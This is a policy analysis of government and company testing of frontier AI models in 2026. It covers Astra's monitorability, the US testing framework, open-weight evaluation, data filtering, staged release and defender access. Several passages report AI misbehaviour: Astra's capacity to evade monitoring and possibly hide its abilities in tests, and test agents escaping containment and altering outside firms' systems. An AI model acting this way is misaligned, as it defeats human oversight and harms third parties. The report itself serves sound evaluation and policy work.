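- **Legibility.** Astra wrote in a more compressed style than earlier models. The testers could generally follow it, but more of its phrases had no clear meaning.
- **Summaries.** Customers see a summary of the reasoning instead of the full text. On long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of these summaries were missing.

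UK AISI concluded that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not test whether it does so. The institute also did not have time to finish testing Astra on tasks where a model acts over many steps, which is where evasion would matter most. It warned that Astra might have seen some of the mathematics problems in training.

OpenAI's own experiments supported the same conclusion, and the company admitted near the top of its report that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. It released the model anyway, with an automatic system that checks Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. The decision may well have been reasonable, but OpenAI made it alone. UK AISI supplied evidence but had no say in how much risk was too much.

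In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that the US administration had reviewed Astra, and he called the review a "productive process". OpenAI's account of why it had delayed parts of Astra's development, published two days before the release, discusses only the company's own tests and safeguards, so it does not show whether the government's review changed anything.

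### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The legal basis for that review is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). An executive order instructs federal agencies and does not by itself impose duties on companies. This one gave officials 60 days to create a secret benchmark and a voluntary framework for testing.

The benchmark measures how good a model is at hacking and sets the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross it, in consultation with several other officials. The NSA spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, so it has a better idea than most of what a serious attacker can already do. It makes sense to keep such a benchmark secret, because a developer who knew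 the tasks could train a model to do badly on them, and the tasks themselves might teach people how to attack. But secrecy also means that a company cannot work out for itself whether its next model will be covered. It has to ask the agencies, which share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose the trusted partners that will get early access to improve their security. In the order's text, the 30 days come before the partners get the model, though news reports usually describe them as a period before release. The order sets no length for the partners' access before public release, so the whole process could take much longer than a month.

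The government's access is subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Companies have good reason to want these terms, because an unreleased frontier model is extremely valuable and a stolen copy without safeguards would be more dangerous than the product on sale. The limits on use also matter because the NSA breaks into foreign networks, and a model that is good at hacking would help it do so. The order leaves the wording of these terms to the framework.

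The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for developing or releasing AI models. A developer can therefore refuse to take part, or take part and release the model despite a poor result, without breaking the order. But the clause limits only what officials can do under that section, so the government keeps its other powers, such as the export controls it imposed on some of Anthropic's models in the same month.

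The length of the review was a compromise. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, a May draft allowed the government up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14. The companies had reason to object to 90 days, because a review that long would have used up roughly the whole lead that the best closed models have over open-weight ones.

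The order has two surprising gaps. First, its benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing biological viruses would apparently fall below the threshold. Second, the order does not mention CAISI, even though a month earlier NIST had called it the industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing. The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, has only a consulting role, and BGR notes that even this role was missing from the May draft.

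### The framework since August

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the document was still unpublished on 10 September. Most of what is known about it comes from people who attended briefings. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft.

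Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, which excludes open models. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", so the officials who apply it have a lot of discretion. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, only some employees may use it, and logs record who does. Officials from several parts of the administration, rather than a single office, take part.

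At the briefing, officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they intend to release. The government then tests what people will use, including the final safeguards, but the company has little time to fix anything serious. A company that learns of a problem three weeks before a planned launch can add a filter or restrict some users, but it would struggle to retrain the model in time. Testing an earlier version would leave more time for repairs but give less reliable results, so it is probably best to test both, as the CAISI agreements would allow.

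OpenAI's Astra is the clearest case of the framework in use. The White House briefed companies on 4 August, and OpenAI released the model 30 days later, on 3 September. The government therefore had the full 30-day review period only if its review began on or before the day of the briefing.

The government had already reviewed at least one model without a framework. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted all relevant parts of government to test and approve GPT-5.6 before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model's abilities resembled those of the closed model Mythos. By September, the White House expected to review new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the practice seems fairly well established for the top two companies.

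It is less clear how many other companies take part. Officials told Axios in August that they were talking to "many more" companies than the three that had seen the draft, but many developers of less advanced models will probably fall outside the scheme. Semafor reports that some in the industry worry that firms left out of the briefings may not volunteer, because they do not know what they would be agreeing to. This is a minor problem as long as the most dangerous closed models come from companies that were briefed, but it would become serious if a newcomer caught up with them.

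### What a month of testing can find

Thirty days is enough to learn a great deal about a model's hacking ability. Most of the tests are automatic, and even Astra's attack on the browser took less than two days in total. But a rushed evaluation can easily go wrong. If OpenAI had stopped the browser test after 24 hours, the result would have been a failure, and the company would have had less reason to call the model critical. A timed test shows only what a model did within the limit, while attackers can take as long as they like.

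OpenAI calls its results a lower bound because better prompts, further training, longer runs or different tools might bring out abilities that nobody saw in testing. The company also found that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to hide its abilities during a test.

A 30-day testing period is less useful for assessing the risk of biological weapons. Written questions are quick to run, but they measure knowledge, and OpenAI thinks one of the main obstacles for a novice is the practical skill of making an experiment work. Testing whether a model helps with that means giving people laboratory tasks and comparing those who have the model with those who do not. OpenAI says more studies of this kind might change its conclusion about Astra. Recruiting and training volunteers and waiting for cells to grow would be hard to fit into 30 days. A government could run such studies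 continuously on released models and use the results to interpret quicker tests of new ones, but its findings about the new models would always be estimates.

Some products also change after the test. On 29 September OpenAI added its always-on agents, dots, to Astra's safety report. They run on the same model but work for longer and with less supervision than a chatbot. The order and the framework both refer to models, so a new product built on a reviewed model would apparently not need another review. CAISI's agreements are better designed on this point because they provide for assessments after release.

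Some harm happens before a model is ready for release. In July, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while taking a hacking test. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks and tightened the isolation of its test environments. A government review of nearly finished models would not have prevented the intrusion, because the danger came from models that were still inside the company. Government testers face a similar risk, since they handle the same kind of model with fewer safeguards. The framework's rules on secure storage and access logs therefore protect the public as well as the companies' secrets.

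### Whether the government has enough testers

NIST's announcement of the 2026 agreements doesn't include CAISI's budget or staff numbers, but the number of evaluations gives a rough idea of CAISI's capacity. It completed more than 40 between August 2024 and May 2026, or about two a month, including assessments of models already on the market. The executive order requires more work but provides no money for it, and agencies must carry it out "subject to the availability of appropriations". The order also directs the government to hire more cybersecurity specialists, but as part of an effort to defend federal systems.

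The number of models is manageable if the threshold stays high. Suppose each of the five companies with agreements submitted four covered models a year and the government used all 30 days for each. The 20 reviews would take 600 days of testing, so an average of between one and two models would be under review at any time. CAISI's past pace suggests that the government could handle this. But companies often release competing models within days of one another, so a team that can test two models at once may get four. Lowering the threshold would also add many more developers than dangerous models.

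A shortage of skilled people is likely to limit testing more than a shortage of computing power. Testers have to design tasks that the models have not already mastered, and they need new ones every few months. Astra scored 100% on one established test of exploiting known flaws, so OpenAI had to build a new test from flaws disclosed over the summer. People who can do this work well earn high salaries at the companies whose models they would be checking, and those who work on classified tests also need a security clearance. UK AISI's unfinished work on Astra suggests that even an institute devoted to such testing can run out of time on a single model.

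This is a good argument for the division of labour that Zelikow and colleagues proposed, in which public evaluators check the quality of a company's tests without repeating them all. A government team could read OpenAI's full results on the browser attack, rerun a few of them and spend the rest of the month on tests that only it can run, such as the NSA's secret tasks. It would have to trust the company for the rest of the results. That seems acceptable when the company reports an alarming result, as OpenAI did with Astra, but less so when it reports that a model is harmless.

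Splitting the work among several agencies may help, because the NSA knows about hacking and other parts of the government know about pathogens and nerve agents. But if each agency runs its own review, the company has to answer the same questions several times within 30 days, and scarce specialists duplicate one another's work. CAISI already brings these agencies together through its taskforce, so it would have been the natural coordinator.

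### The case for starting with voluntary tests

A common objection to voluntary testing is that companies can refuse. Its defenders reply that a legal duty could not have produced the same cooperation so quickly. In 2024 neither companies nor governments knew which tests were informative, how to move an unreleased model safely into a government laboratory, or how much officials could be trusted with it. A law would have had to specify these things before anyone had tried them. Companies that feel compelled also tend to hand over only what the rule demands, and it is hard to write a rule that covers every kind of help an evaluator might need.

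The record partly supports this reply. Developers now regularly hand over versions of their models without safeguards, which few companies would do for an agency they distrusted. They have also fixed flaws that the tests revealed. The agreements survived a change of president, and NIST says their drafters left them flexible so that testing could keep up with the technology. The alternative in the United States was also no law, rather than a good one. Altman told Axios that he had expected Congress to set up a basic framework after he testified in 2023, but it never did.

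Politics can disrupt testing even when a company and an agency trust each other. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI before release. It wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes a blunter explanation: "Because they're American companies". Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute.

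The administration soon dropped the request. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give Britain early access (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). The interruption was short, but Britain could do little except wait, and it affected the institute that had just published the most detailed government findings on Astra.

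The argument about trust and skill therefore justifies starting with voluntary tests much better than it justifies keeping them voluntary. The testers now have two years of experience, and most of it would carry over to a mandatory system. A mandate would add access to developers who do not want to be tested. So far, no leading American company has openly refused its own government. Describing OpenAI's choice about Astra, Altman said the process was voluntary, "But we of course did it," which suggests how much freedom a large company feels it has.

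## Testing and staged release of open-weight models

When OpenAI released Astra, it relied partly on an automatic monitor that runs on the company's own machines and can stop a task. If OpenAI had published Astra's weights instead, anyone could have run the model without the monitor, and the same test results would have been a reason not to release it. Developers of open-weight models therefore need different tests and have to finish them before publishing the weights.

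### What the tests have to assume

Testers of open-weight models have to assume that people will run them without their filters and refusals. The safety nonprofit SaferAI compared Z.ai's GLM-5.2 with closed models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused hacking tasks so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the test, while GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks it received. If Anthropic published Claude's weights, people would soon run the model without those refusals, so the hacking test that SaferAI could not finish would be the most important one.

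Testers also have to assume that someone will train the model further. Tse and colleagues want developers to measure the most that a well-resourced attacker could get out of the weights, not just what the model does at release. Few people could retrain a model the size of K3.1 Pro, but one competent team is enough, because it can post its version for everyone else to download. Transformer reports that Hugging Face already carries thousands of versions of advanced open models whose makers deliberately removed the safeguards. In research that Tse and colleagues cite, removing safeguards increased dangerous ability more in larger models. Ordinary customers can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they fine-tune it on harmless data.

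No later correction will reach every copy of an open-weight model, so testers also have to anticipate what people will do with it for as long as it remains useful, including with software that does not exist yet.

For these reasons, Tse and colleagues argue that developers should treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. They leave how much lower to an overall judgement that also considers how well a society could withstand the harm. For example, a hacking ability that would be unacceptable today might be tolerable once hospitals and banks have fixed their software.

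*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". The paper proposes that evaluators write down, before they start, what kind of attacker they have in mind, including the attacker's skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, funding and available time. This matters because a finding that a model gave no real help to a lone student with a free week may not hold for a funded group with two years.

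### How many developers do this

*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the American research organisation RAND, argues that most existing tests were designed for closed models and fail to account for the particular risks of open weights. It proposes "proportional evaluation" instead. The researchers reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family fulfilled all four of the practices they number PE1 to PE4, and most fulfilled none.

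Tse and colleagues, who cite this work, describe what testing for open weights should involve:

- The developer fine-tunes the model for harmful purposes under controlled conditions and measures how capable it becomes. They call this a necessary step before any open release at the frontier.
- Outside auditors get full access to the weights and the model's internal workings, because its answers alone do not reveal what tampering could achieve.
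- Testers try many kinds of modification against any safeguard that the developer has built into the weights.
- The developer compares the results with existing open and closed models to estimate what the release would add.

Some of the 37 families in the RAND finding were probably well below the frontier, and Tse and colleagues themselves ask only for a simplified evaluation of such models, so the finding does not mean that 36 releases were reckless. But *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, released in the same sixteen months, scored above OpenAI's GPT-5 on many well-known reasoning tests. The weakness of most open models is not enough to explain why the count was only one family out of 37.

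### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in 2025, its researchers set a useful precedent by testing how dangerous they could make the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this method malicious fine-tuning. The researchers trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden piece of text. They then compared the results with those of other open and closed models.

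*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. The best models were within five points of the estimated score of a human expert. But other open models that anyone could already download, including DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, did about as well as gpt-oss. OpenAI concluded that its release might increase biological risk, but not substantially.

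While the method could still be changed, OpenAI sent an early draft with preliminary results to several outside reviewers, including the evaluation group METR. METR (2025) counts 17 recommendations from the review, nine of which OpenAI reported adopting. METR had marked six as urgent and believes OpenAI at least partly addressed all of those. One was to run further checks on ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols. An earlier version of the test had overestimated what the models could do, so OpenAI switched to a corrected version and reran every model.

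METR examined only whether the method could show that a hostile user might train gpt-oss up to the "High" danger level in OpenAI's safety policy, not whether OpenAI should publish the weights. Still, the 17 recommendations came before release, when they were more useful because publishing weights is irreversible. The arrangement required no law or treaty, only a developer willing to show its draft to critics.

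Other developers were under no pressure to copy it. Transformer notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations.

Thinking Machines, an American company led by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, did something similar in July 2026 for its first open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes tests by four outside organisations. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for help with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research for signs that the model would scheme against its users or sabotage their work. None found a meaningful increase in risk over existing open models. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the company published Inkling's weights at launch but held back Inkling-Small's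 until it had finished testing.

Thinking Machines also fine-tuned both models, but only to comply with harmful requests, and then measured what they could do. OpenAI went further and trained gpt-oss to become better at the dangerous tasks themselves. A determined attacker would try both, so the Inkling results are probably a weaker guide to the worst case. This limitation matters little for a model the company itself places below the frontier, but it would matter a good deal for a stronger one.

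### What a government can add

The joint test of Kimi K3 by CAISI and UK AISI in July 2026 was independent, unlike a developer's own tests, but it was incomplete as a test of open weights. The agencies examined K3 while Moonshot still offered it only as an online service, so they presumably could not fine-tune it as an attacker with the weights could. K3's scores on the hacking tests are therefore a minimum. Someone with the weights, a good dataset and a few months might get past step 17 of the simulated attack.

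Once K3's weights were published, either agency could fine-tune the model without asking permission. Such a test would come too late to inform K3's release, but it would show how much ability hostile training adds to a model of that size. A government needs to know this to interpret quick tests of the next one. It would be even better if developers gave the agencies the weights a few weeks before publication. American companies already give CAISI versions of closed models with reduced safeguards, and a developer about to publish its weights has much less to fear from a leak.

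Özcan and colleagues propose a larger role for public institutes such as UK AISI, which would set thresholds for open release and publish their methods. They suggest using "safety cases", in which the developer states exactly what it claims about a model's safety and links each claim to evidence. They also propose pairing the institutes with national security agencies. The agencies would contribute classified knowledge to the design of the tests, and the institutes would turn the findings into guidance that developers anywhere could use. A Chinese developer could follow this guidance even if it would never give an American agency access to its unreleased models.

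### Safeguards that survive publication

The most durable safeguard for open-weight models is to keep dangerous material out of their training data. UK AISI and EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, were among those who worked on this approach in 2025. O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological hazards from a model's training data, then tried to teach the model the missing skills through fine-tuning. The model was more than ten times as resistant to this fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from an international group of scientists. Casper and colleagues put the filtering at less than 1% of the computing that training required, although the filter also removed many harmless documents. Tse and colleagues report that models trained on filtered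 data did no worse on unrelated tasks.

Safeguards added after training are so weak that, even after a tenfold improvement, a determined attacker could probably still pay for the extra fine-tuning. But the attacker would also need suitable training text, which for advanced biology may well be harder to get than computing time.

Casper and colleagues report, however, that Wallace's team found filtering ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss. They suspect that results depend heavily on the details of the filtering, and complain that developers rarely publish how much data they removed or what it cost, so nobody can compare attempts. In the studies so far, filtering seems to work when it removes a whole field of science, but poorly on narrow topics or on general attitudes such as a readiness to refuse harmful requests.

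Thinking Machines offers a plausible explanation of why biology is a good candidate for data filtering. Much of the dangerous knowledge consists of particular experimental findings, such as which conditions or materials worked. A model learns these from particular documents and could not easily work them out by reasoning. The company admits that this is a hypothesis and that a clever enough model might reconstruct what the filter removed.

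Hacking is a harder case because attackers and defenders need almost the same knowledge. Moonshot's cuts to K3.1 Pro's training data left most of the model's hacking skill intact, which is consistent with this overlap. Deeper cuts would presumably have made the model less useful to people who look for flaws in order to fix them.

Filtering has two other limitations. First, a model trained without information about a pathogen can still use a document about it that someone supplies, so filtering hinders a novice more than someone who already has the relevant papers. Second, mistakes are expensive to fix, because a developer may not discover that a filter failed until the end of a long training run, when the remedy is to retrain the model from scratch.

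Filtering training data is a good subject for cooperation between companies and governments. Developers know what is in their data, but not necessarily which of ten thousand virology papers would help someone build a weapon. A defence laboratory might know, but would not want to publish the list. It could instead run a secret filter over the developer's data, or check a sample of what the developer's own filter let through.

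Developers have also tried to remove dangerous knowledge from finished models. Tse and colleagues are sceptical because these methods tend to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and other researchers have recovered it with very little further training. A newer idea is to confine the dangerous abilities to a separate part of the model during training and leave that part out of the published version. If this worked, a company could give the full model to vetted defenders and the reduced one to everyone else, but researchers have demonstrated the method only at small scale.

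### Release in stages

A developer whose model fails the worst-case tests has options between publishing it and withholding it entirely. Özcan and colleagues propose sorting models into tiers by demonstrated safety. Most models would remain open to everyone. Riskier ones with clear scientific value would go only to researchers whose credentials the developer had checked, much as UK Biobank shares medical data. Other researchers could work in a sandbox, a controlled environment where they run experiments on a model without getting a copy of its weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may not fit safely into any open tier.

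Thinking Machines describes releasing a model in stages as evidence comes in. The model might begin as an online service for a small group, then become a monitored service for the public, and eventually be released with open weights. In between, the company can offer fine-tuning on its own machines. This lets customers adapt the model to their data, which gives them most of what they want from open weights, while the company can still watch for abuse and cut off access. Besides limiting risk, the stages let defenders fix their systems and safety researchers study the model from the inside, and the public service shows how people actually try to misuse it.

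Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai, say the company first gave the model to vetted security partners in controlled settings, then opened it more widely through an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues' own scheme lets developers skip these stages if even the worst modified version of a model poses a broadly acceptable risk.

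Suppose a company builds a model called Larch. Before testing starts, the company and a government institute agree to score its dangerous abilities in biology and in hacking from 0 to 100. The limit is 70 for an online service, 60 for downloads by verified researchers and 50 for publishing the weights.

1. *Tests inside the company.* Larch scores 35 in biology and 40 in hacking as it stands, mainly because it refuses many of the tasks. After hostile fine-tuning it scores 56 and 58. Larch may run as an online service but the company may not publish it. A tester who had looked only at the first pair of scores would have let it through.
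2. *Defenders.* Companies that make browsers, operating systems and hospital software use Larch for eight weeks to find flaws in their own products. The next gate opens when they have repaired most of the serious ones.
3. *The public, under supervision.* Anyone can now use Larch and fine-tune it on the company's machines. Over three months the company compares the misuse it sees with what it predicted. If Larch turned out to have a dangerous ability that everyone had missed, the company could shut it down at this point.
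4. *Verified researchers.* Forty laboratories download the weights and promise to keep them secure. One finds a better way to train the model and raises the biology score to 59.
5. *Publication.* Common software is now harder to attack, so the institute raises its limit for hacking from 50 to 60, and Larch passes with 58. Nothing comparable has happened in biology, where better vaccines and hospital preparations take years. The limit stays at 50 and Larch fails. The company trains a new version without the hazardous biology texts, which scores 44 after hostile fine-tuning, and publishes that one.

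The fourth gate needs more caution than its position in the list suggests. A company can undo every step before it, but a single leaked copy from one of the forty laboratories would have the same effect as publishing the model. A sandbox therefore seems better for a model with high worst-case scores, though researchers would find it less convenient.

Real developers have no agreed numbers like Larch's. Thinking Machines says it has not yet settled what evidence should justify moving a model to the next stage, what should halt it, or how to measure whether defenders are ready. It has promised a more detailed standard. Until there is one, "staged release" can describe almost any delay. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights twelve days after launching the model, which technically counts as a stage but was too short for most organisations to test and install a fix.

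A staged release with many gates can also leave a model permanently closed. The company earns money from the online service at every stage except the last, and can always find a reason for one more study. Mozilla's ranking of leading models already has a separate category for those with "weights promised, not shipped". Fixed dates for each decision would help, as would a rule that the company must give its reasons when it refuses to move to the next stage.

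Competition discourages developers from adopting release gates. Larch would have needed at least five months to pass its gates, and a rival might well have published an equally capable model by then. Gates work best when several developers accept them, which is one reason to involve governments.

### Open models and the US testing framework

The US government has so far kept out of these decisions, since its testing framework, as officials described it in August 2026, covers only closed models. According to Axios, the document also explicitly says that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes the exemption to a successful campaign by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association against restrictions on Chinese open models. MacCarthy thinks they won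 more than they should have.

The exemption for open models looked temporary almost from the start. Officials told companies at a briefing on 4 August that they were considering adding open models to the framework, according to the Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include them once they reached frontier-level capabilities.

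The White House has not publicly confirmed the change since then. In late September Hedlin still called the government's policy on open-weight models a critical question that had received surprisingly little attention, even as President Trump hosted China's president and many policymakers were thinking about AI safety. Because the framework is secret, developers who missed the briefings may be unable to find out whether the exemption still holds.

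Meta provides the clearest example of MacCarthy's case for including open models. During a hacking test, its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet because the company running the test made a mistake, and the model altered another firm's internal systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of a newer version, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the rules described in August, publishing them would exempt the new model from a review that a closed version might have to undergo, even though Meta could correct a fault in a closed version far more easily. Özcan and colleagues had warned of the same problem in Europe, a two-tier system with rigorous scrutiny for closed models and very little for open ones of similar ability.

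The government can test what an open model is able to do without its safeguards, as CAISI already does with closed models. This is the result that matters for open weights, because anyone can remove the safeguards. People who favour the exemption often argue that this makes reviewing an open model's safeguards pointless, but a review does not have to be about safeguards. MacCarthy replies instead that people can strip the safeguards from closed models too. That is true but not a very good answer, since the company that hosts a closed model can notice and respond.

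MacCarthy goes further and wants a ban on models that fail review, enforced by the United States against repositories and cloud companies. Foreign developers would have to pass the same review before selling to Americans, which would give Washington leverage in its talks with China. But the ban would also turn a voluntary review into a licensing requirement.

The more serious objections concern cost and competition. In response to Anthropic's call for mandatory testing, the legal-software company CaseMark asked who would decide which models are capable enough to need testing, who would run the tests, and who would pay. The same questions apply here. CaseMark gives the example of a small laboratory that has to find a six-figure sum before every release, and argues that a process only rich companies can afford will protect those companies, even if nobody intended it to. This is a good reason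 to exempt small developers but a weak one for exempting Amazon or Meta, and a high threshold would separate the two groups fairly well.

Another worry is that reviews would slow American open models but not Chinese ones. In October, Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) called Chinese laboratories the global default for open weights and proposed a "safe harbor" for open weights in response. A safe harbor normally gives legal protection to people who meet certain conditions, so it need not conflict with testing. A government could protect developers from some lawsuits if they let CAISI examine their weights before release. Raschka calculates that in early December 2026 the leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the best closed models, almost twice as far behind as the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. A 30-day review would add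 slightly to a lag that already exists, and a developer could run the review alongside its own final tests.

The reported plan to wait until open models reach the frontier might never take effect if "frontier" means the best closed models of the day, because open models could stay three months behind indefinitely while becoming far more dangerous than anything on sale now. The plan also reverses the advice of Tse and colleagues, who would apply the strictest limits to open weights because nobody can recall them after release. Setting the threshold at a fixed level of ability would avoid both problems. On Raschka's general index, which does not measure hacking separately, Ergo has caught up with the best closed models of early June, the month when officials stepped in to review GPT-5.6 before its release.

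## Early access for defenders and shared warnings

A dangerous ability usually appears first in a closed model. Before an open-weight equivalent arrives, the developer can let browser makers, banks and power companies use the model to repair their own systems. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls this period a "defender's window". How much it helps depends on how long it lasts and how quickly people can fix the flaws the model finds.

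### How far open models trail on hacking

In July 2026, UK AISI estimated that open models lag four to seven months behind closed models on hacking. It gave both kinds of model the same tests, looked for the closed model that each open one matched, and compared their release dates.

One test was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen needed only a general technical background, and eight would usually take someone with at least ten years' experience in security. Each model got five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it.

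The seven-month figure comes from the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, where GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the same test than a closed model that was seven months older and had never been at the frontier, so the headline range describes the best open model better than it describes other open models. The institute trusts this comparison less than the one based on short tasks because it has few such simulations and cannot tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or loses track during a long task.

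XBOW, which sells automated security testing, had a similar impression. According to Aspen Digital, the company thought GLM-5.2 would have been the next Mythos if it had come out six months earlier.

The estimate may already be out of date. It matches open models with closed ones released up to February 2026, before the large jumps in April with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months. On Raschka's general index, the best open model trailed closed models by only about three months in December. Defenders should probably plan for the short end of the range.

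Developers can still lengthen the window by giving defenders a model before its public release, or without any public release at all.

### Who gets early access

In early April 2026, Anthropic gave early access to its Mythos Preview model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain software that much of the internet depends on, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that it kept the model off the market because no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing such a model.

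In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and health care. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it chose them because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most of them, the company estimates that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each partner has to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it gets access, because an attacker who broke into a poorly secured partner's systems could use the model too. On request, Anthropic also gives qualifying customers' security teams the tools that it and its partners have used with Mythos Preview. These tools help its public models map a large program, divide the search for flaws among many copies of a model and sort the results.

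Anthropic chose these partners after talking to the US government, among others. The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), signed on the same day as the June expansion, gives officials a formal part in choosing the trusted partners who get a covered frontier model before the public. The stated purpose is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. A separate clause directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

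The order does not specify how officials should choose partners or what partners must do with the flaws they find. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, warns companies that they may have to disclose sensitive information and agree to keep working with the government. Officials can help choose partners because they know which systems foreign spies are trying to enter. But American hospitals run software from all over the world, and a list of partners that favoured American companies would leave many flaws in that software unfixed.

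### From a finding to a fix

Partners who search their own code can repair it without asking anyone. In about six weeks, the partners and Anthropic found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

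Open-source software takes longer because the people who find the flaws are seldom the people who can fix them. Anthropic has used its models to search more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the results, which stood as follows on 2 November:

1. Claude flags a suspected flaw. It had flagged 37,966.
2. One of six outside security companies tries to reproduce the flaw, rates its severity and writes a report. These companies had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009.
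3. The project's maintainers receive the report privately. They had received 5,087 across 680 projects. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of these directly, without the outside check, in some cases because maintainers asked for them.
4. The maintainers reply, write a fix and release it. They had acknowledged 3,635 reports and fixed 629.
5. Anthropic publishes the details, normally 90 days after discovery or about 45 days after a fix. Until then it publishes only a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, which lets anyone check later that the company has not altered its record of the flaw.

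On 22 May the same dashboard had shown 1,596 reports and 97 fixes, according to a copy of the figures that Openwall (2026) posted. Over the next 164 days, Anthropic added about 650 reports a month and maintainers fixed about 100 a month. Unfixed reports roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear them, even if Anthropic sent nothing new.

These figures are rough. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so the true number of fixes is probably higher. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) acknowledges that many reported findings were duplicates, which the company stopped counting in November. VulnCheck, a security company, found more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones in Anthropic's public ledger, and doubts that over 90% of the findings are real. It cites the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring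 data, who received five findings from Mythos and judged only one to be a real vulnerability. But even if half of Anthropic's reports were worthless, the rest would still have arrived more than three times as fast as the fixes.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. The ledger partly addresses this complaint for open-source software, but the partners' 10,000 flaws are much harder for outsiders to check.

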